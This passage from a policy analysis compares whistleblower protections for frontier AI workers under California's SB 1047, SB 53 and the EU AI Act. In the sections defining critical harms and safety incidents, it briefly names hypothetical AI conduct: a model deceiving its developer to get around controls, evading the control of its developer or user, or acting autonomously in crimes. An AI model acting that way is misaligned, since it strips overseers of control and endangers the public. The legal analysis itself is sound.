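- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

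For a harm to count under the bill, a model had to cause or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm from a model that repeated a chemistry textbook. The bill did not specify how many casualties qualified as "mass" casualties.

### What developers would have had to do

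The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

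Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Biden's executive order, by comparison, only required companies to report the tests they chose to run.

Each year from 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and a senior executive would have signed a statement of compliance. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Examples include the theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting autonomously. The 72 hours would have begun when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe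 that an incident had happened.

The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, that meant about $10 million and $30 million. But the attorney general could seek these sums only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. If a company skipped its tests and no such harm or threat resulted, the state's main recourse was a court order to make it comply.

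### The whistleblower section

In June the bill protected only employees who told the attorney general that their company was breaking the new rules. The analysis by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's committee opened with the Right to Warn letter, and Wiener agreed to expand the protections. Bauer-Kahan said she had helped add them because insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

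The bill's whistleblower section would have barred developers and their contractors and subcontractors from retaliating against employees. It defined "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing the risk of critical harm. A self-employed expert whom a company hired to test a model for biological risks would have qualified. The section did not mention former employees, however, so someone in Kokotajlo's position would have had to persuade a court that the definition included him.

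The bill would have let employees report a breach of the safety duties or an unreasonable risk of critical harm from an AI model, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". This wording would have closed the gap that the Right to Warn signatories had complained about. Employees could also have reported risks from models below the compute threshold, provided that their employer had developed a covered model or was a contractor to a company that had. An engineer could therefore have reported a small but dangerous biology model at a large company but not at a small one.

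The employee needed "reasonable cause to believe" that her information showed a breach or a risk.

To be protected under the bill, an employee had to take her information to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The bill did not protect disclosures to federal agencies, Congress or newspapers. The attorney general or the commissioner could publish her complaint if this served the public interest, after removing confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public.

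The bill would have required developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, open also to contractors' staff who worked on covered models, and to give anyone who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, the company would have had to share the reports with officers and directors who were not implicated in them, so that an executive could not suppress a complaint about himself. But the clause that banned retaliation covered only disclosures to the two state officials. Other clauses implied that internal reports were protected too, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would have protected internal reports about violations of law. An employee who warned her manager about a danger that broke no law would have had weaker protection.

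The remedies were the weakest part. An employee could ask a court for a temporary order, for example to get her job back while her case continued. Because of a drafting error, this clause, read literally, applied only to violations of its own subdivision, which prohibited nothing. The attorney general could sue for damages and for the Labor Code's civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. The bill gave employees no express right to sue for lost pay and set no burden of proof of its own. A dismissed worker would probably have sued for wrongful dismissal instead, and the bill would have supplied the statute that such a claim needs in California.

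Finally, the bill would have barred companies from using employment terms, including confidentiality agreements, to stop employees from going to the two officials. It did not otherwise restrict non-disparagement agreements, so OpenAI could still have asked departing staff never to criticize it in public. The National Law Review said the section took "notable steps" towards the letter's four principles. That is fair, but the section did little to protect open criticism and nothing to protect people who went to the press.

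In May 2024, the bill would not have helped the OpenAI tester who thought one week was too short for testing GPT-4o. By the committee's estimate, OpenAI had no covered model then, so the whistleblower section would not have applied to the company. She would be much better off if the same thing happened after OpenAI had trained a covered model. If the company's protocol promised three weeks of biological testing and she told the attorney general that it had taken one, she would be reporting a breach. If the protocol gave no duration, she could still argue that a week fell short of the "reasonable care" the bill required in testing. OpenAI would disagree, as it did in 2024, but the dispute would now concern a legal duty, and she would need only reasonable grounds for her view.

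Kokotajlo made a similar claim about a real case. He told the news outlet CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the necessary approval, and that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. But a model of that time would have been far below the bill's threshold, so his argument applies only to larger models that companies trained later.

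### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the state council of the Service Employees International Union supported it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have been covered, endorsed it in late August. In September more than 100 current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta urged Newsom to sign. Supporters mostly argued that the companies had already promised to do what the bill required. They said that if OpenAI and Google intended to keep the commitments they had signed in Seoul, a law requiring a safety protocol would require little extra work from them, and it would also bind the companies' future leaders.

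Meta, Google, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the main business associations opposed the bill. So did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist at Stanford. Some of their complaints were out of date by the final vote. Y Combinator claimed in a letter that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. That was an exaggeration even when the bill required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the final version dropped that penalty. Others feared that every open model would need a built-in off switch, but the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled.

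Meta had a better argument about open models, which anyone can download and change. Under SB 1047 a developer had to consider what others might do to its model after release, including removing the safeguards. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but Meta can't recall a model that people have downloaded. If tests showed that cheap fine-tuning would make an open model give advice on weapons, the bill might have forbidden its release. Supporters would reply that such a model shouldn't be released, but the duty would still have burdened open developers more than closed ones.

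OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on 21 August that it supported the goal of safe development but that Washington should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks were a national security matter and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, since the company did object to enforcement by state agencies. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts. The main federal effort was Biden's executive order, which remained in force for five more months. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that OpenAI's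 opposition disappointed but did not surprise them.

Anthropic took a position in between. In July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It wanted the state to punish companies whose poor protocols contributed to a catastrophe, rather than prescribe what the protocols contained, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. When the company first applied its own policy to a product, it had found the policy ambiguous in many places. Wiener accepted some of the changes, such as dropping a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limiting penalties where no harm had occurred. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

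### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted more of Wiener's case than of OpenAI's. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill determined which models it covered.

Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He had a point, and it looked stronger four months later when DeepSeek released R1, which fell far below the bill's compute threshold. The state agency could have lowered that threshold from 2027, but the $100 million condition would still have excluded cheap models. However, missing some dangerous models is a reason to extend the bill rather than veto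 it, and the veto left the large models without state safety rules too. Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. That test is sensible for hiring software, which does no harm until someone uses it to reject applicants, but it is poorly suited to weapons risks. If a general chatbot can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can do so for a customer who signed up for homework help. Under the bill, the developer would have tested a model as a whole for critical harm, without a separate procedure for each basic function.

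Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, apparently meaning evidence of how their capabilities were developing. The committee's staff had admitted that models above the threshold might prove harmless, so the threshold was partly a guess. But the need for better evidence was also some reason to sign the bill, because the companies held much of that evidence and the bill would have required them to test their models, keep the results and show their work to auditors.

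The message does not mention the whistleblower section.

### Whether anyone objected to protecting whistleblowers

The large companies that opposed the bill hardly discussed its whistleblower section in public. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about it in their long letters to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment when asked. OpenAI did not mention the section in its letter and, when asked about it, pointed to an earlier statement about its own whistleblower policy. The business associations' arguments in the committee's analysis concern liability, cost and open models.

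Silence about the whistleblower section gives later drafters only weak evidence that nobody objected to it. Opponents who wanted a veto did not need to bargain over one section, and publicly attacking whistleblowers would have looked terrible three months after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements.

Anthropic never asked for a veto, but it objected to the breadth of the bill's whistleblower protections. It told the Appropriations Committee that such protections "make sense", but that the draft was too broad and could lead to "spurious" reports that leaked intellectual property or disrupted companies over matters barely related to catastrophe. It wanted to protect only reports of false statements about a safety protocol or failures to follow one. It also wanted to exclude contractors, because the wording seemed to cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors. In its August letter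 to Newsom, Anthropic still called the protections "overly expansive" and "subject to abuse", although it expected the burden to be manageable.

The worry about leaks seems overstated for the final text, which protected disclosures only to two state officials and required them to redact confidential information before publishing anything. The complaint about contractors was more accurate, because a catering firm could have been a "contractor", but the ban would have affected the caterer only if it punished a worker for going to the state. Anthropic's narrower wording would have had a larger effect on the people who test models, because it would have removed protection from an employee whose company had fully followed its protocol but was about to release something dangerous.

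So the scope of the whistleblower protections was controversial in 2024, though the principle was not. Wiener kept the protections in his slimmed-down 2025 bill, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) reported. Their terms became part of the bargaining with industry in the last weeks before the bill passed, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors from the protections among the changes.

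## The European Union's AI Act and Whistleblower Directive

The European Union has put safety duties and whistleblower protections in separate laws, whereas SB 1047 combined them in one bill. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, from food safety to public procurement, and a single sentence in the AI Act of 2024 extends it to breaches of that act. A directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law, so an AI worker's protection also depends on which country's law governs her job.

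### What model providers must do

Under the AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is a "provider". Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk, normally those above the 10^25 threshold, must also evaluate their models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission counts weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks.

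The act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, which is instead set out in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the act.

Signatories to the code's safety chapter write a framework for managing systemic risks and, before putting a model on the market, send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report other serious harm. It also recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model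 before release.

Numbers like these can help a whistleblower. The tester who thought one week was too short for GPT-4o had no official standard to cite in 2024. A tester at a signatory company today could point out that her five working days were a quarter of the recommended time. Her employer would answer that a recommendation in a voluntary code isn't law, and could cite *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. But the duty to evaluate the model is in the act itself, and a large departure from the code would be decent evidence that the company had not met that duty.

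METR notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A researcher worried about a model that exists only inside the company may therefore struggle to identify a breach.

### Who can report, and what

Article 87 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. The article has no AI-specific definitions or remedies, so everything else comes from the Directive.

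The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, unpaid trainees and the staff of suppliers. Former workers also qualify, as do job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Kokotajlo would have qualified after he resigned, if he had a breach to report. SB 1047, by contrast, left the position of former employees unclear. Workers don't need to be responsible for safety to qualify. The payroll clerk from the trucking example would qualify because the Directive also covers transport safety.

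The directive also protects people who help a whistleblower, colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation, and organizations that the whistleblower owns or works for. This matters for third-party evaluators, which test developers' models. If an evaluator's employee reported a developer to the authorities and the developer cancelled the evaluator's contract, the cancellation could count as retaliation.

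A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the EU rules. The worker can report a reasonable suspicion of a breach, including one that hasn't happened yet but very likely will. To be protected, she must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. She keeps her protection if she makes an honest mistake, but member states must penalize people who knowingly report false information.

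These definitions cover much of what American law missed in 2024. LawAI gives the example of a company that knowingly releases a model able to help with biological weapons. An American employee might have had no offence to report, but EU law requires the company to reduce systemic risks, so the release would probably breach that duty.

Still, Article 87 requires some connection to the act. A well-founded warning about a dangerous model may not qualify for protection if the Commission doesn't class the model as posing systemic risk. The American state laws on frontier AI, by contrast, protect some reports of danger whether or not the company has broken a rule.

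### Where a report can go

Under the Directive, a worker can report inside her company or go straight to the authorities. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the worker within three months what they are doing about it. Governments must encourage workers to try this channel first where it is likely to work and the worker sees no risk of retaliation, but a worker who skips it keeps her protection. National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days too, and they have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. A worker who reports to an EU body such as the AI Office gets the same protection as one who reports to a national authority.

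The Directive can also protect a worker who goes to the press or publishes her information. She qualifies if she has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline. She can go public without reporting first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. The same applies if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the company might destroy the evidence.

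The Right to Warn letter did not specify who would decide that the normal process had failed, and the Directive partly solves this problem by setting deadlines. If the authority has done nothing by its deadline, the worker can go to a newspaper. If it has acted but she considers the action too weak, a court may later have to decide whether that action was "appropriate", and she bears the risk of guessing wrong.

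Three months is also a long time in AI development. Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights next week, and an engineer believes it has skipped the required biological tests. She can't wait three months, so she would have to rely on the danger of irreversible damage. She has a good argument, but she would have to act before any court had accepted it.

### Proof, remedies and contracts

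In a retaliation case under the Directive, the worker has to prove that she made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". An American truck driver has to prove more, because he must also show that his complaint contributed to his dismissal. The Directive's presumption also has no time limit, while California's applies only if the employer acts within 90 days of the report. But the Directive doesn't require the employer's evidence to be "clear and convincing", as American trucking law does, so national rules determine how strong it must be.

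The Directive forbids many forms of retaliation, including threats, bad references, industry-wide blacklisting and financial loss. Cancelling a former employee's equity or excluding them from a tender offer would probably count as retaliation. Member states must make temporary relief and full compensation available, but the Directive leaves the amounts and procedures to them. It also provides no whistleblower awards, which are usually a share of the resulting penalty.

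Workers can't waive these rights in any contract, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration. A worker isn't liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement or revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. She can still face prosecution if she committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information. OpenAI's exit agreements could not lawfully have stopped a worker covered by the Directive from reporting a breach. Their ban on disparagement might still have applied to criticism that revealed no breach, such as a former employee's opinion that the company was growing too fast.

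### When the protection began

This protection has covered reports under the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. The Future of Life Institute's list of exceptions does not give Article 87 an earlier date, and the 2026 amendments did not change the general date.

When protection for people who report breaches of the act came into force, the act's duties on general-purpose models had already applied for a year, and its bans on practices such as harmful manipulation for eighteen months. When the Commission opened its channel for insiders in November 2025, it warned in its published answers to common questions that there was "no legal protection against retaliation" for people who broke non-disclosure agreements to report breaches of the act, as quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

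*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) notes that the Directive already covered certain cases involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. For example, an employee who discovered that her company was training a model on illegally collected medical records could have reported a breach of data protection law.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) goes further and argues that the AI Act is a product safety law, so the Directive covered it from the start. The argument is plausible, and a lawyer could have added that the Directive also covers breaches "relating to the internal market", which the AI Act aims to improve. But the Directive's product safety provision refers to a list of laws in its annex. By the end of 2024, EU legislators had updated the Directive for several other laws but not for the AI Act. They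 would also have had less need for Article 87 if the Directive had already covered the act. An employee who relied on the Directive before August 2026 would have risked her career on a reading of the law that the Commission did not share.

### The AI Office's channel

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is an online channel through which people with a professional connection to a provider can report to the AI Office. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning the person's identity. According to Pingen, the office commits to confirming receipt within seven working days, saying within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

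AIWI, which advised the AI Office on policies for its whistleblower channel, describes the channel as the first in the world dedicated to AI professionals. Three designated staff members receive reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI says that no other EU-level body had committed to the Directive's confidentiality standards for national authorities, but acknowledges that it can't verify how well these safeguards work in practice.

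Anonymity protects whistleblowers less when few people know the information. If only four people at a company have seen a test result and one of them reports it to the AI Office, the company may be able to work out who did. Encryption can't prevent that, so legal protection matters even to people who report anonymously. The Directive covers anonymous whistleblowers whose employers later identify them.

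The office also invites a wider range of reports than the law protects. According to AIWI, the office welcomes information about any activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A worker who reports a danger that breaches no EU law could therefore find that the Directive doesn't cover her.

Neither the Commission's page on the tool nor its announcement about enforcement in August 2026 gives figures for reports received. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their national authorities, but this duty doesn't cover the AI Office. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether insiders use the tool much, or whether an insider's report has started any investigation.

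### What the Code of Practice adds

Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to promoting a "healthy" risk culture. According to METR's summary, ways to do this include not retaliating against employees who give authorities information about systemic risks, letting staff challenge decisions about risk, and maintaining channels for raising concerns. Signatories also commit to telling workers every year about their whistleblower protection policy.

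The non-retaliation clause is broader than the Directive in one respect, because it covers information about systemic risks whether or not the company has broken a law. It could matter to a tester who believes a model is dangerous but accepts that her company followed every procedure. However, the clause is a commitment companies make to a regulator. The AI Office could consider a breach when judging whether a signatory complies with the act, but a dismissed employee can't use the code to get her job back.

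The annual notice may be more useful than it appears, because researchers won't use the AI Office's channel if they have never heard of it, and those who know only their confidentiality agreements may assume they can't speak to anyone. But a company can send the notice and still have a weak policy.

### National differences and staff outside the EU

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to write the Directive into national law, and many missed the deadline. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay and penalized four other countries the same day.

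The national laws implementing the Directive differ because it sets only a minimum. Ireland's law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule. France's covers threats to the public interest. Germany's is narrower, mostly covering crimes, certain regulatory offences and breaches of listed laws. If OpenAI dismissed a tester in its Dublin office for warning the authorities about a dangerous model, she might win a claim under Irish law without proving any connection to the AI Act. A colleague in Munich who gave the same warning would have a harder case under Germany's narrower law.

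National whistleblower laws create another uncertainty. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly throughout the EU, but Article 87 refers to the Whistleblower Directive, and directives generally bind private employers only through national law. If a country's whistleblower law lists the EU acts it covers and omits the AI Act, an employer could argue that its worker has no claim. A court might well reject this argument by reading the national law in light of Article 87, but a worker deciding whether to report could not be sure of that.

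A larger limit is that most frontier developers, and many of the people who test their models, are American. The AI Office accepts reports from anywhere, but AIWI warns that EU law would not protect an employee in California from retaliation. METR likewise says the protection depends on a contract under EU law. The Directive doesn't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London either, because Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting it. Britain does have its own whistleblower law.

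Suppose a tester in San Francisco tells the AI Office that her company released a model in Europe without properly evaluating it, and the company fires her. She has reported a breach of a binding law to the right regulator, but section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects reports about violations of federal, state or local law, and the AI Act is none of these. AIWI suggests that she might have protection through the SEC if her information also showed that the company had materially misled its shareholders. She would have to report separately to the SEC, so she would need a lawyer before contacting Brussels.

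### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on the same day that whistleblowers gained their protection. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million.

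The 2026 amendments gave the office further powers over many AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, and an insider could tell them which records to ask for. But they have no right to enter premises outside the EU, and the records of a test run in San Francisco may be kept there. To get those records, the office would have to rely mainly on its power to demand information, and a former employee may be the only person able to tell it that the company's answer was incomplete.

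The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal investigation against a model provider in the first two months. Its announcement of 3 August mostly describes preparations, including a panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The lack of fines means little so far, since investigations of large companies usually take far longer than two months.

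Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Until then, an employee who reports that one of these older models was never properly evaluated may not be reporting a breach.

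## California's SB 53 and its whistleblower protections

In 2025 Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, a milder bill than his SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed the year before. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and mainly requires frontier developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk. It also protects some of their employees who report a danger that breaks no law. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does not cover such reports.

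### The June 2025 policy report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts for advice on governing frontier models. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote under the experts' direction took no position on any particular bill. Its general approach was "trust but verify": the state should get developers to publish what they know about their models' risks, and outsiders should be able to check it, with whistleblowers as one means of doing so.

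The report left open whether protections should cover contractors as well as employees. It said that covering contractors might make companies more accountable, but that companies might then need more reporting channels and legal arrangements. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that the experts had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, which goes further than the report did.

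The experts came closer to recommending what people should be able to report. Like the Right to Warn signatories, they saw that most whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct. They suggested that lawmakers consider covering more than that, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. They deliberately left out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, although they called both essential. Wiener could therefore cite the report in favour of protecting people who warn of dangers that break no law, but it gave him little help with remedies.

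The report also favoured a "safe harbor" for outside researchers who test models in the public interest, so that companies couldn't threaten them with lawsuits or account bans, but SB 53 includes no such protection.

### What developers must do

The enacted text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have started to. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The main duties are these:

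- A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
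- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large one adds summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
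- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large ones may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks either. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

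Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and go up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but owes no penalty under the act.

The most useful words in this list for a whistleblower are "comply with". Since the start of 2026, a large frontier developer that ignores its own safety policy has broken a California statute rather than only a promise, so an employee who reports it is reporting a violation of law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this expansion of reportable safety problems as the act's major success.

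The weakness is that each company writes its own framework. The act lists the topics but sets no standard for testing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the last week of the session, says the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. An insider can easily recognize a violation if the framework promises a specific biological test before every release, but not if it promises "appropriate evaluations". A company's lawyers will presumably prefer the vaguer wording.

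SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents gives insiders limited help because the law defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds require harm to have occurred: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control that causes death or injury. A company therefore need not report stolen weights under this duty until the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth kind, which can occur before any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

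### Who can report, and what

SB 53 put its whistleblower clauses in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, which work alongside section 1102.5. Section 1102.5 already protects any employee who reports a violation of state law, including a violation of SB 53. The new sections also protect reports of dangers that break no law, but only if the person reporting is a "covered employee".

The act defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could cover a dozen people at a company or much of its staff. The whistleblower clauses use a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of model weights that causes loss of property. LawAI points out that anyone in information security is in some sense responsible for that risk. On a narrow reading, only safety team members who work on catastrophic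 risk would qualify. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

A covered employee who wants to report a danger must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows all of the following:

1. The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".
2. The danger results from a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
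3. The harm would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Some large dangers fail this test. If a criminal gang directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, the attack doesn't count because it has human oversight, even if many patients die. A risk that kills hundreds of people one at a time doesn't count either, because there is no single incident. The act also excludes risks from information available in a similar form elsewhere, and from "lawful activity of the federal government".

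The whistleblower clauses apply to more models than the rest of the act because they refer to foundation models, not only frontier models. A covered employee can therefore report a dangerous model that took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, if her employer has also trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. But the act defines a foundation model as one with broad training data and general uses, so a specialized biology model might not qualify. SB 1047 would have let employees report such a model.

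As under the trucking law, an employee who turns out to be wrong keeps her protection if her belief was reasonable.

### Where a report can go

A covered employee can make either kind of report to the attorney general, "a federal authority", someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The act doesn't protect disclosures to the press or the public. LawAI and other critics of the act doubt that a member of Congress is a federal authority.

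SB 53's list of protected recipients oddly omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. Section 1102.5 still protects an employee who reports a violation to that office, because it covers reports to any government agency, but neither law protects her if she warns the office about a danger that breaks no law. The list may also exclude some in-house investigators. A colleague who receives a report must be a covered employee or have authority over the person reporting, so a company lawyer who investigates complaints but has neither responsibility for safety incidents nor authority over that person may not qualify.

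Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. These terms closely resemble those in SB 1047 and should make it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint.

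SB 53's internal reporting process and its ban on retaliation use different tests. An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. To win a retaliation case, she needs reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that an employee who reports a sincere but poorly supported concern has used the process properly, but has no claim under SB 53 if her employer identifies her and punishes her. The act doesn't prohibit the employer from trying to identify her.

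Employees can report to the attorney general through an existing whistleblower hotline. According to the committee's analysis, the attorney general must keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. LawAI's claim that the external channels carry no confidentiality requirement is therefore not quite right. Confidentiality is less clear after the initial review. The attorney general may pass a report on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list doesn't include the whistleblower's identity.

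### Notices, contracts, proof and remedies

Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about these rights. It can either post a notice at work and make sure that new and remote staff get an equivalent, or write to each covered employee every year and have them acknowledge the letter. A company that chooses letters has to decide who its covered employees are. A signed acknowledgement gives a worker useful evidence if the company later argues that she was never covered, but a worker who received no letter may wrongly conclude that she has no rights.

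A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. This rule would have overridden OpenAI's old confidentiality terms if they had prevented a safety researcher from reporting to the attorney general. It does not affect a promise never to criticize the company in public. The definition of a covered employee also does not mention former employees. A researcher who reported a danger after leaving the company would have to argue that she still counted as an "employee". She would not have to argue this under the EU's directive.

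SB 53 sets the same burden of proof as the trucking law, including the "clear and convincing" standard for the employer. But it has no equivalent of section 1102.5's 90-day presumption of retaliation, so an employee who reported a danger but no violation would have to show that her report contributed to the company's decision.

Courts can order temporary relief quickly. An employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing relief would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins her case, the court can award her attorney's fees. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that whistleblowers can sue for themselves, while only the attorney general can enforce the act's other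 duties.

The act doesn't mention damages, lost pay, reinstatement as a final remedy, or whistleblower awards.

### How the protections changed in 2025

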